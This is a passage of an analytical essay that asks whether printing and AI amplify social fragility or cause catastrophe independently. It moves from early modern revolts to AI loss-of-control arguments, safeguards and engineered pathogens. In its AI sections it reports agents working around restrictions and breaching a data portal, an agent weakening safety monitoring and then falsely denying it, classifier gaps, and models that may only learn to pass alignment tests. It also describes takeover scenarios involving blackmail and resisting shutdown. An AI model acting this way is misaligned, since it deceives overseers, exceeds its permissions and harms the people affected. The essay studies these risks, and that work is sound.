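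Multiplying the terms assumes this interaction without proving it. Stachowiak and Pasek accept the product as a reasonable starting point but note that no fundamental theory requires it. A researcher would have to show that the product predicts revolts better than a sum does. Stress is also an index and not a probability, so a country that scores 8 is not necessarily eight times as likely to have a revolution as one that scores 1.

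Goldstone's indicator has no term for print, but print could act through the term for mass mobilization. If cheap pamphlets raised that term by half, they would add 0.5 to the stress of a country at 1, and 4 to the stress of a country at 8. Print would then be an amplifier. The numbers are only illustrative, but treating print this way resembles how Goldstone treats newer technologies. In *Professor Goldstone*, an interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, he lists debt, surplus elites and popular grievances as the recurring stresses. He discusses the internet and AI separately, as things that change how people mobilize and resist.

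### Criticisms

Goldstone's doctoral committee rejected his first proposal. One member, Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure, and doubted that the historical data were good enough. The data are still uneven, and Goldstone described his price figures as best for England, fair for the Ottoman Empire and spotty for China.

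The historian Lawrence Stone dismissed the indicator in a 1992 review. In a 1993 letter to The New York Review of Books, Goldstone objected that it was not a "laundry-list" of causes, because it traced how they combined over time. Stone replied that Goldstone's general argument was "not an unreasonable one", but he called the indicator "pseudo-scientific" and complained that Goldstone had still not explained how much weight he gave each factor, or why. In the letter, Goldstone wrote that stress in England peaked in the 1630s, stayed high in the 1640s, eased in the 1650s and rose again in the 1660s, then fell to very low levels by the 1680s. The rise in the 1660s fits his argument poorly, since no second civil war followed. In 2017 he instead described a peak from 1640 to 1660 and a decline afterwards.

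Goldstone's 2017 essay also responds to newer criticism. Britain's population grew faster than the rest of Europe's in the early nineteenth century, but Britain had no revolution, which Goldstone had attributed to its early industrial growth. Donagh Davis and Kevin Feeney argued that mass emigration to current and former colonies had relieved the pressure, and Goldstone agreed that he had given emigration too little weight. He also denied that his theory was a "dumb" one that predicts the same result everywhere. Population growth acts on institutions, so the same pressures might produce a civil war in one country and a populist president in another.

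That is a good answer to Skocpol's complaint about passive animals. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any political trouble that follows a rise in stress can count in its favour.

Turchin's version uses equations to estimate the size of the elite where records are missing. Stachowiak and Pasek found that small changes in the settings greatly altered the results. For Poland in the 1990s, the equations implied that 93% of the population belonged to the elite, though the index as a whole still matched the fall of Polish communism surprisingly well. These flaws do not affect Goldstone's figures for the seventeenth century, which did not come from Turchin's equations.

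For the argument about print, the theory's main weakness is that it explains little about the Reformation. Goldstone says Europe had no major revolts between about 1450 and 1550, when he thinks population hardly grew, but Luther's break with Rome and the German Peasants' War both fell in that period. He also reports that Sheilagh Ogilvie, an expert on German history, disputed whether his model applied to Germany. The theory is still a serious rival to print as an explanation of the English Civil War.

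### The Hussites

The Council of Constance condemned the Czech preacher Jan Hus as a heretic, and he died at the stake in 1415, a generation before Gutenberg's press. In 1419 his followers in Prague threw town councillors out of a window, and Bohemia went to war. The Hussites defeated five crusades between 1420 and 1431. They also fought one another, and in 1436 the moderates among them reached an agreement with the Church that let ordinary believers receive wine as well as bread at communion. A largely self-governing Hussite church survived in Bohemia until the Habsburgs suppressed it in the 1620s.

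Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019) write in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* that earlier attempts at reform, including the Hussite movement, were "unable to get off the ground", partly because they had no press to spread propaganda before the Church could react. A later version of the paper repeats the claim. The claim is background to a study of whether towns with public clocks were more likely to acquire presses, and the study's data on religion in 1530 and 1600 do not test it.

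The claim is wrong as it stands, because the movement did take hold. The Church had time to respond with armies, but the movement defeated five crusades and kept its own church for nearly two centuries.

It is more plausible that presses may explain some of the difference in how far the two movements spread. The Hussites won few lasting converts outside Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia, while Luther's movement spread across northern Europe. But the Hussites preached mainly in Czech, and most of their neighbours to the west spoke German. Luther's German was understood in dozens of territories, and many of their rulers stood to gain from a break with Rome. Hus had learned from the writings of John Wycliffe, which reached Prague from Oxford in handwritten copies. Scholars could evidently get heretical books without a press, though a shoemaker in a distant town probably could not.

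The Hussites show that neither a religious war nor a lasting regional break with Rome required print. Moeller's slogan, "without printing, no Reformation", could still be true of the sixteenth-century Reformation, which was much larger and spread much faster.

### The Celali revolts

From the 1590s to the 1650s, rebels known as Celalis repeatedly took over parts of Anatolia. Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul since about 1500, but no press printed books in Turkish until the 1720s, so pamphlets like Luther's played no part in the revolts.

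In Goldstone's account, the trouble began with the army. Ottoman cavalrymen lived on the revenue of estates that the sultan assigned to them, at values fixed in cash. As prices rose, they could no longer afford to equip themselves, and their number fell from 87,000 in the 1560s to 8,000 in 1630. The government replaced them with salaried troops and landless peasants. It trained the peasants as musketeers, hired them for a campaign and then sent them home, and many became bandits. Students from overcrowded religious schools joined them, as did provincial officials who had lost out in the competition for posts. In 1657 a rebel leader, Abaza Hasan, set up his own government.

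Orthodox clerics were also in conflict with the Sufi orders, mystical brotherhoods with a large popular following. When the state closed the orders' lodges and imprisoned their members, some of their followers turned to the Celalis. Religious ideas therefore reached ordinary people without printing presses and contributed to revolt.

The Celali revolts are strong evidence that an upheaval can threaten a major state without print. They do not show that technology was unimportant. The government had taught thousands of poor men to use muskets and then stopped paying them, so guns are the technology most likely to have amplified the crisis. The empire survived, but we don't know what would have happened if the rebels had also had presses. Printed manifestos might have united the scattered bands or made no difference.

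### Presses in Italy and Spain

Venice, Rome and Milan were among the ten cities that printed the most before 1500, according to Boerner and colleagues. Spain had presses by then too, while Wittenberg had none. The Reformation began in Wittenberg rather than Venice, which suggests that busy presses were not enough to cause it.

Protestant ideas reached Italian readers. In 1543 a printer in Venice published the *Beneficio di Cristo*, a devotional book that borrowed from Calvin and sold widely. The pope had set up the Roman Inquisition the year before, and it destroyed the book so thoroughly that scholars later thought no copy had survived. This counts against Eisenstein's idea of fixity, since printing thousands of copies did not protect the text from censors. In Spain, the Inquisition broke up small Protestant groups in Seville and Valladolid in the late 1550s. So print was not enough to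 cause a Reformation, even when it carried Protestant ideas.

Boerner and colleagues call conditions in the Holy Roman Empire "ideal" for Luther. Lords ruled small territories, many cities governed themselves, and powerful men who wanted to weaken the Church protected reformers. But Italy was also divided into many states, so political division cannot be the whole explanation. Rulers' potential gains from breaking with Rome probably mattered more. Several Italian ruling families had relatives among the cardinals, and the Spanish Crown already had great influence over the Church in its lands, so they had less to gain than a German prince.

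Print did little harm in Italy and Spain, although neither was especially stable. Foreign armies fought over Italy for decades and sacked Rome in 1527, and the cities of Castile rose against their king in 1520. Goldstone also counts both countries among those that suffered crises in the seventeenth century. Catalonia and Portugal rebelled against the Spanish Crown in 1640, and Naples followed in 1647, but none of them turned Protestant.

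Italy and Spain were therefore fragile in some ways but not in the way that mattered for a religious split. A country can have weak finances and strong censorship, or the reverse. If print amplifies fragility, we need to specify which kind, because a general ranking of countries by fragility would not have predicted where the Reformation succeeded. These countries' resilience to Protestantism is also not evidence that they were well governed, since much of it came from prisons and executions.

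### Woodblock printing in China

In late Ming China, schools expanded, more people learned to read, and popular books ranged from morality tales to novels. The trade in these books was particularly lively in the lower Yangtze region, which also had followers of Wang Ken, a Confucian teacher who preached that all men were equal.

In the 1640s bonded labourers in the region rebelled. A contemporary described them sharpening hoes into swords, calling themselves "Levelling Kings" and making their masters kneel while they asked what right anyone had to call them serfs. Goldstone thinks these revolts were unusually similar to Western revolutions, but they did not bring down the dynasty. The rebel armies that took Beijing formed around soldiers who had deserted the northern frontier because nobody paid them. Mounted couriers whom the government had dismissed to save money joined them. Some of the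 gentry also went over to the rebels, and the Manchus then conquered the country.

This suggests that books had more effect on what rebels demanded than on whether the state fell. But the lower Yangtze also had more trade and more bonded labour than the north, and either could explain the demand for equality.

Woodblock printing cannot by itself explain why the Ming fell in 1644 rather than 1544, since China had it on both dates. Chinese publishers issued many more books after the mid-sixteenth century, but this increase is weak evidence that printing contributed to the fall. As with Hammond's argument about England, it is too easy to find a rise in output shortly before any crisis.

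A better reply is that a technology can amplify a crisis without determining when it happens. In the four invented risks, a country that always has the hazard faces a 2% risk while it is sound and 12% once it becomes fragile. The risk rises when the country becomes fragile, but most of the increase would not happen without the hazard. Printing could have amplified crises in China in this way for centuries without anyone noticing a connection.

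The Chinese case rules out an effect so large that no society with printing could stay stable for long, because the Ming dynasty lasted 276 years. A small independent effect is still possible. If printing had added 1 percentage point to the risk of upheaval each year, it would have caused about seven extra upheavals in seven centuries, which nobody could distinguish from China's many other rebellions.

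We also cannot learn from the Chinese case whether a new technology is more dangerous than a familiar one, because China's officials and scholars had adapted to printing long before the Ming. The early years of woodblock printing would be a better test. Hammond's main historical example, the English Civil War, has the same limitation as the Ming case.

### Print and what came after

Print may still have influenced what people built after these states broke down, even if it did not decide whether they broke down. Goldstone argues that ideas mattered most during this rebuilding. English Puritans expected to create a new world, and some of that openness to change survived in the institutions of the later seventeenth century. Ottoman and Chinese reformers blamed corruption and wanted to restore the practices of their empires at their height, and both states became more conservative. In *A review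 essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023), he cites this part of his work in reply to critics who say he leaves out culture.

Print might explain some of the contrast, since English radicals published a huge number of pamphlets in the 1640s. But Chinese scholars had printed books too, and many used them to argue for a return to older teachings. Printing could spread either kind of programme, so the difference must come at least partly from what people already believed.

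### The limits of a few cases

One clear counterexample can show that print was not necessary for upheaval, or not sufficient. Measuring how much print raised the risk takes much more evidence. These societies differed in language, religion, geography and government, so there are far more possible explanations than cases to test them on.

The cases are not independent either. The pope and the Spanish Crown had seen what happened in Germany, so they policed printers more harshly. Italy after 1540 therefore does not show how printing would have affected a Catholic country that had no warning. A similar problem would arise in comparing the first country harmed by a new technology with those that had time to learn from its experience.

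We can also easily call a state fragile just because we know that it fell. Goldstone's indicator helps avoid this because debts, wages and student numbers can be measured before a revolt. A fairer test would be to calculate stress for many territories around 1500, including ones where no upheaval followed, and then check whether presses made more difference where stress was high. Goldstone's data are mostly for whole countries and Rubin's are for cities, so researchers would first have to collect tax and wage figures for hundreds of small places.

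## AI as an independent cause of catastrophe

The main reason to think that AI could be an independent cause of catastrophe, even if print was not, is that an AI agent chooses the steps of its task itself, including some that nobody asked for. A printing press copies whatever its owner puts into it. Presses worked the same way in Venice and Wittenberg, and the results differed because the authors, rulers and censors differed.

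### What a press cannot do

If an AI agent takes a harmful step that its user never requested, there may be no offender to deter, and the agent may finish before anyone notices. By contrast, authorities can arrest a gang that uses AI agents to rob banks. A pamphlet could do harm only after someone wrote it, a printer agreed to print it and readers acted on it. Authorities could intervene at any of these stages, as the Inquisition did in Italy and Spain.

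An agent can also respond to defences by trying another route when one is blocked, whereas the copies of the *Beneficio di Cristo* could not react to the Inquisition. In the second account of the bank attack, the neighbouring country recovered because its backups were intact. An agent planning to bring the country down would have looked for those backups first.

AI systems also now do some of the work of building their successors, unlike printing presses, which played no part in designing better ones. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

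### Large models as another kind of print

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing by estimating which words are likely to follow which. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

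On this view, AI can still do harm. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier technologies of this kind transformed societies for good and ill. Before 2008, for example, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to growing trouble in the housing market. People tempered the effects of print with editors, peer review and libel laws, and those of markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators. If AI is the same kind of technology, the harm it does will depend heavily on institutions like these, which would make it more of an amplifier.

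Their account of where a model's knowledge comes from still seems right, but their view of what AI systems can do is outdated. In March 2025 they wrote that all AI systems were very far from the human capacity to act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, though they saw no reason in principle why an AI system could not eventually do so. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, reported that by June 2026 agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Some of these jobs would take a person weeks, and they are hard to do without testing, noticing failures and changing plans.

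An AI agent can be dangerous without motives of its own, because the means it chooses to finish an assigned task can do damage. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with their own motives. They may be right about the motives, but that would not rule out this kind of damage. Sienicki and Sienicki add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a system might seek more resources and continued operation because they could help it complete its task, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints.

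Ada Palmer objects to this view because she sees generative AI as a late product of the computer revolution. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she says people in Silicon Valley ask whether they have lived through six such revolutions, ten years apart. She tells them there has been only one, which also includes the internet, mobile phones and social media. The novelist Ken Liu gives an example that fits her argument. Over several decades, companies turned customer service from a respected profession into reading from a script, which made it easy to replace the staff with a language model.

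Palmer is probably right that some of what people blame on AI began long before it, but a late stage of a revolution can be more dangerous than the early ones. Phones and social media needed people to use them, and even computer worms, which spread by themselves, could not make a new plan when the first one failed. Palmer also criticizes what she calls "Great Forces" history, in which events unfold mechanically and nobody has any choice. Her criticism fairly warns against predicting disaster as the inevitable result of progress. But the usual argument that humans could lose control of AI is conditional, and its best-known proponents think governments could still prevent the outcome.

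### The loss-of-control argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and its researchers set out their case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). The argument has four premises when the role of safeguards is made explicit.

1. AI systems become far more capable than people, including in science, business and war.
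2. At least one such system pursues aims that its makers did not intend.
3. Safeguards fail to stop it in time.
4. The result overwhelms even a well-governed society.

AI would be an independent cause only if the fourth premise is true. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, AI would be an amplifier, because a system could escape control and wreck fragile countries, but sound ones would survive.

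Suppose the first premise has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the other three has a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If the fourth has only a 10% chance, the total falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, but real estimates are often 10% or higher. An Anthropic researcher has put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026). Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying in 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. Anyone who puts the risk above 50% and thinks loss of control is the only route to disaster must consider each premise more likely than not, given the ones before it.

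For the first premise, Bensinger and colleagues argue that once computers can do a task, they usually come to do it much better than people. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike war and business. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software problems that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tests were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

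Progress since then makes the first premise more likely. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

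### Unintended aims in 2026

Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligent system would very likely have the wrong goals. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding good results in training, so the model may learn goals that earned rewards but differ from what the developers wanted. This mismatch may not show in current models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" (they behave as people want) but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

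In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody requested. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. Another had breached an Australian Medicare data portal.

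The companies and their critics disagree about what these incidents mean. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that Claude had hacked outsiders because of misconfiguration and that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. OpenAI suggested that its agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

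Excessive persistence would be less alarming than a hidden goal, because an agent trying only to finish a task should stop when the task is done. The disclosures show that agents sometimes cross a boundary to complete a task, and that at least one gave a false account of what it had done. They are not evidence of a long-term plan to take power. They therefore support a weak version of the second premise, that agents use harmful means, much better than the strong version, that agents pursue harmful goals.

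### Why the risk was low in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Its claims correspond roughly to the first three premises. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It is less confident about the safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have such misalignment. Its previous report rated the overall risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

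METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded from examples withheld from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither.

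If limited capabilities are the main reason for the low risk, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem with a simple formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is how much AI systems can do at time t, C_control is how well people can understand, monitor and stop them, and G is the gap between the two. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that there is no common unit for measuring the two. A widening gap may also still leave an adequate safety margin. METR's judgement suggests that, in Anthropic's case, most of that margin came from low capability.

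Better safeguards could replace it, but it would be hard to tell when they were good enough. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on them. She reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after the incidents, so developers can respond to warning signs. But that response depended on agents making mistakes that people noticed.

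### Would a well-governed society survive?

None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's analysis of misalignment is about how well society would cope if the safeguards failed. The fourth premise therefore has the least direct evidence, although whether AI is an independent cause or an amplifier depends on it.

The fourth premise is that AI will become so much stronger than human institutions that the difference between good and bad government will stop mattering. Similarly, in the board game Go, a professional usually beats a program of ordinary club strength, while a beginner usually loses to it. Both lose to the strongest programs, so the difference in their skill no longer affects the result.

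The Elo rating system for chess and Go can quantify this. A player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Suppose a conflict with an AI system worked like a game, with a fragile country rated 1600 and a sound one rated 2000.

| AI system's rating | Chance it defeats a fragile country | Chance it defeats a sound country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
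| 1200 | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| 1600 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 2000 | 91% | 50% | 41 points |
| 2400 | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| 2800 | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

The system rated 1600 is mostly an amplifier, and the one rated 2800 is almost a pure independent cause. A technology can therefore change from an amplifier to an independent cause as it improves, so experience with earlier versions could mislead people. If well-run countries coped easily with every AI system up to 1600, their record would be weak evidence of their chances at 2400.

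In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with the armies, the power stations and physical control of the computers on which AI runs, whereas both players in Go start with an empty board. A strong Go player can lose to a much weaker one who begins with several stones on the board, so an AI system would need a larger lead than the Go comparison suggests, unless people handed over their advantages first. Companies and governments already give AI agents access to important systems because it is useful. A country that could still run its power grid without AI would be in a better position than one that could not, so its institutions would still affect the outcome.

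In many stories about AI takeovers, the system bribes or blackmails officials or sets rival factions against each other. These methods work best where officials are corrupt and factions already hate each other, so such stories are closer to the amplifier account than they seem. The fourth premise is more plausible if the system can win without much human help, perhaps by inventing a weapon nobody can defend against.

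To judge whether AI is an independent cause, it is more useful to compare societies that exist or could realistically exist soon than to measure them against an ideal one. If the best-run of these would fall along with the worst, AI is an independent cause within that range, which Mackie would call the causal field. If every society without a defence counted as fragile because a wiser one would have prepared, no shock could ever overwhelm a sound society, and the fourth premise would be false whatever AI could do.

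A harder problem is that one country's fragility can endanger another. A system that escaped control in a badly run country could use computers there to attack a well-run one. If both countries fell, comparing them would make AI look like an independent cause, even though the disaster could not have started without the fragile country. The table of four invented risks cannot represent this, because each country's risk in it depends only on that country's own condition.

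Even if people lost a conflict with an AI system, the loss might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that each step towards human extinction needs its own argument, because people live in many places and conditions, and some may survive and adapt even after a global disaster. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes. A well-governed society might be better at rebuilding, as after an earthquake, but if a hostile system were still running, it could block repairs, and people would have to defeat it first. Permanent loss of control therefore seems easier to defend as a prediction than extinction, since a system that already had control would not need to kill people to keep it.

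The fourth premise is plausible for AI systems far more capable than today's and weak for systems only slightly more capable than people. Nobody knows how large a lead over people the premise requires. The argument concerns a sudden loss of control, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes from an accumulation of smaller harms.

### An engineered pathogen

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without acting on its own, by helping someone make a pathogen more contagious or deadlier than natural ones. Grey and Segerie classify this as misuse and argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what used to require teams of experts.

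How much AI adds to the risk depends on what an attacker could have done without it. If the attack would have succeeded anyway, AI did not raise the risk, as with the criminals in Mackie's example whose boss had replacements ready. Companies study this in "uplift" trials, which compare how far people get with and without a model's help. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen concerning results in these trials and has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

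The main safeguards are classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. They can fail for mundane reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months. So the chance that someone obtains dangerous help depends partly on how carefully a few companies check their own systems, and hardly at all on how well the eventual victims are governed.

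The victims' institutions matter more once the pathogen starts to spread. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer. Suppose a country with good public health can cut transmission by 60%, through testing, isolation and advice that people trust, while a fragile country can cut it by only 20%. If each case would otherwise infect two people, the number falls to 0.8 in the first country, where the outbreak dies out, and to 1.6 in the fragile one, where it spreads. If each case would otherwise infect six people, the numbers are 2.4 and 4.8, and the outbreak spreads in both countries.

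The milder pathogen is an amplifier, and the more infectious one is closer to an independent cause. Even with the more infectious one, slower spread gives the sound country more time to develop a vaccine, and more of its people will probably take it. Good institutions help less when nobody knows what to do. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and no government of the time, however well run, knew what was spreading it.

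A pathogen is also less dangerous than a hostile AI system in one way, because it can evolve but can't plan. It won't find and sabotage a country's vaccine factories, so a government's preparations are more likely to work. The pathogen case is therefore mixed. AI may raise the chance of an attack by a similar amount everywhere, but the number of deaths still depends heavily on where the disease spreads.

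### Haste and weak oversight as causes

A critic could object that none of these disasters would be purely technological. Companies release systems too early because they fear their competitors, and governments fail to supervise the companies. Grey and Segerie count such competition among their "risk amplifiers". If haste and weak oversight are institutional failures, perhaps AI causes catastrophe only through institutional weakness and is never an independent cause.

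There is plenty of evidence for the first half of this objection. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Amodei argues that a company has far more influence on its rivals' behaviour if it is among the leaders, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to unilaterally slow or stop if it could not give adequate assurance about risk. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

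Competition also limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a disaster followed, an inquiry would easily find institutional failures.

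But the failures would be in the organizations that build and supervise AI, which is different from fragility in society at large. Suppose a construction company builds a dam badly and the inspectors miss the defects. When the dam breaks, the flood destroys a well-run town in the valley as completely as a badly run one.

Suppose that AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe when developers and their supervisors are careful and 6 points when they are careless, in sound and fragile countries alike. Carelessness then accounts for 5 of the 6 points. But k, the interaction between AI and the fragility of the country at risk, is zero, so AI is still an independent cause in the sense used here. Institutional failure would be a cause of the disaster, as the critic says, but it does not follow that AI amplifies fragility in the societies it harms.

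The distinction is less clear in countries with leading AI companies. A government that has lost the ability to pass laws or hire competent officials will probably be bad at supervising AI, so such decay in those countries could make a disaster more likely. New Zealand could do little about that. Even if its government were excellent and its people trusted one another, a company in California could still lose control of a system that harmed them.

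Better supervision may not be enough either. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone, even the most careful developer, builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. If they are right, a supervisor could help only by stopping the project. One could reasonably call a failure to stop it an institutional failure, but only a few companies and governments would have failed, and good government elsewhere would offer no protection.

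## AI acting through weak institutions

In the second account of the bank attack, AI agents ruined a country whose banks had neglected known flaws and whose central bank had lied. Those weaknesses existed before the agents, but AI could also have created them. Suppose the banks had dismissed the engineers who knew how to restore the records because AI agents were cheaper, and after years of forged recordings, people no longer believed anything in the governor's voice. A reporter outside the banks would see the same queues, but the country would have stayed sound if AI had never been used there.

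Writers who expect AI to do its damage through weak institutions often fail to distinguish the claim that AI exploits existing weaknesses from the claim that it creates them. A well-run country has little to fear if AI only exploits existing weaknesses, but if AI also creates them, being well run today may not protect a country in ten years.

In Ken Liu's example of customer service, AI exploits an existing weakness and may create a new one. Managers had scripted the work long before a language model took it over, which made staff easier to replace than if they had been allowed to use their judgement. Once a company has dismissed those staff, there may be nobody left who can deal with a case the model gets wrong.

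### AI as a risk factor

In 2019 the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the term "structural risk" for the harm AI can cause without misuse or malfunction, when it "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". For example, if two nuclear powers each fear that the other's AI will locate their missiles, both may keep their weapons on higher alert, even though nobody has misused an AI system. The term applies whether or not the structure was already weak. AI may have worsened an old rivalry between the two powers, or they may have been on good terms before it.

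*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies similar thinking to the largest catastrophes. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might end in the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The paper suggests that AI was already a risk factor in 2022, when no system was close to being able to take over the world.

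They argue that algorithms that choose what people see on social media can deepen political divisions, which makes legislators less willing to compromise on laws about pandemics or the climate. They also argue that an AI arms race could raise the chance of a nuclear first strike, and that misinformation can discourage people from getting vaccinated. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, they expect AI to have no significant effect beyond these general ones. AI can't change how often asteroids strike, so any risk it adds must come from a worse response.

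A risk factor need not be an amplifier, since Ord's definition also covers something that raises the risk equally everywhere. The definition also doesn't distinguish exploiting weakness from creating it, and the paper has examples of both. The Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant. An AI system that helped people make pathogens would be exploiting that neglect. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook's feed algorithm to assemble large groups of like-minded users and gradually prime them to accept disinformation. In that case, AI helped create the weakness that the agency exploited.

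Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these routes as a diagram but do not estimate the strength of the links. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the premises of the loss-of-control argument, so a long route can be unlikely even when every step seems plausible.

### A formula for fragility that AI creates

The formula for the four invented risks, R = b + ca + df + kaf, treats fragility as fixed. One more line lets AI change it:

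f = f0 + m·a

A country's fragility before AI arrives is f0, and m is how much fragility AI adds. The total, f, runs from 0 (sound) to 1 (completely fragile), and the other numbers are unchanged. Suppose a country begins sound, so f0 = 0, and AI makes it completely fragile, so m = 1. Its yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% without AI and 1 + 1 + 2 + 8 = 12% with it.

AI's total effect is now c + d·m + k·(f0 + m) points. In this country, 1 of the 11 added points is the direct effect, c. Another 2 are the risk that any fragile country faces, which this one would have avoided without AI. The remaining 8 come from AI acting on the fragility it created. AI causes the full rise, although 10 of the 11 points work through fragility.

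| Country | f0 | m | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and stays sound | 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Sound, and becomes half fragile | 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 7% | 6 points |
| Sound, and becomes fragile | 0 | 1 | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Fragile from the start | 1 | 0 | 3% | 12% | 9 points |

The last two rows show that whether AI is an independent cause can depend on when we measure fragility. If we sort countries by their condition before AI arrived, AI adds 11 points to the risk in the sound country and 9 in the fragile one, which makes it roughly an independent cause. If we sort them by their condition just before the disaster, both are fragile, and a third country that stayed sound has a risk of only 2%, so AI looks like an amplifier. A regulator preparing for an attack next month should use the later measurement, because it has to take the banks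 as they are, but a government deciding how far to rely on AI over the next decade should not.

The same problem can mislead researchers who try to make a fair comparison by choosing countries that are equally fragile now. They would find a difference of 9 points in risk between a fragile country with AI and one without it. For the country that began sound, this leaves out the 2 points of risk that came with becoming fragile.

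Much therefore depends on m, which probably depends on institutions too. A well-run country might notice the damage and repair it. If its institutions kept m down to 0.1, AI would add only 2 points and would be an amplifier however we measured. Nobody has measured m for any country.

It could even be negative. If AI agents repaired every old flaw in a fragile country's banks and made the country sound, then f0 = 1 and m = −1, and the country's risk would fall from 3% to 2% despite the new hazard. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could help people deal with existential risks, but mostly leave its benefits aside. Their paper is a reason to think that AI can make societies more fragile, not that it does so on balance.

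### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event drives humanity extinct or leaves it unable to recover. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes resources and resists shutdown because its only goal is to make paperclips.

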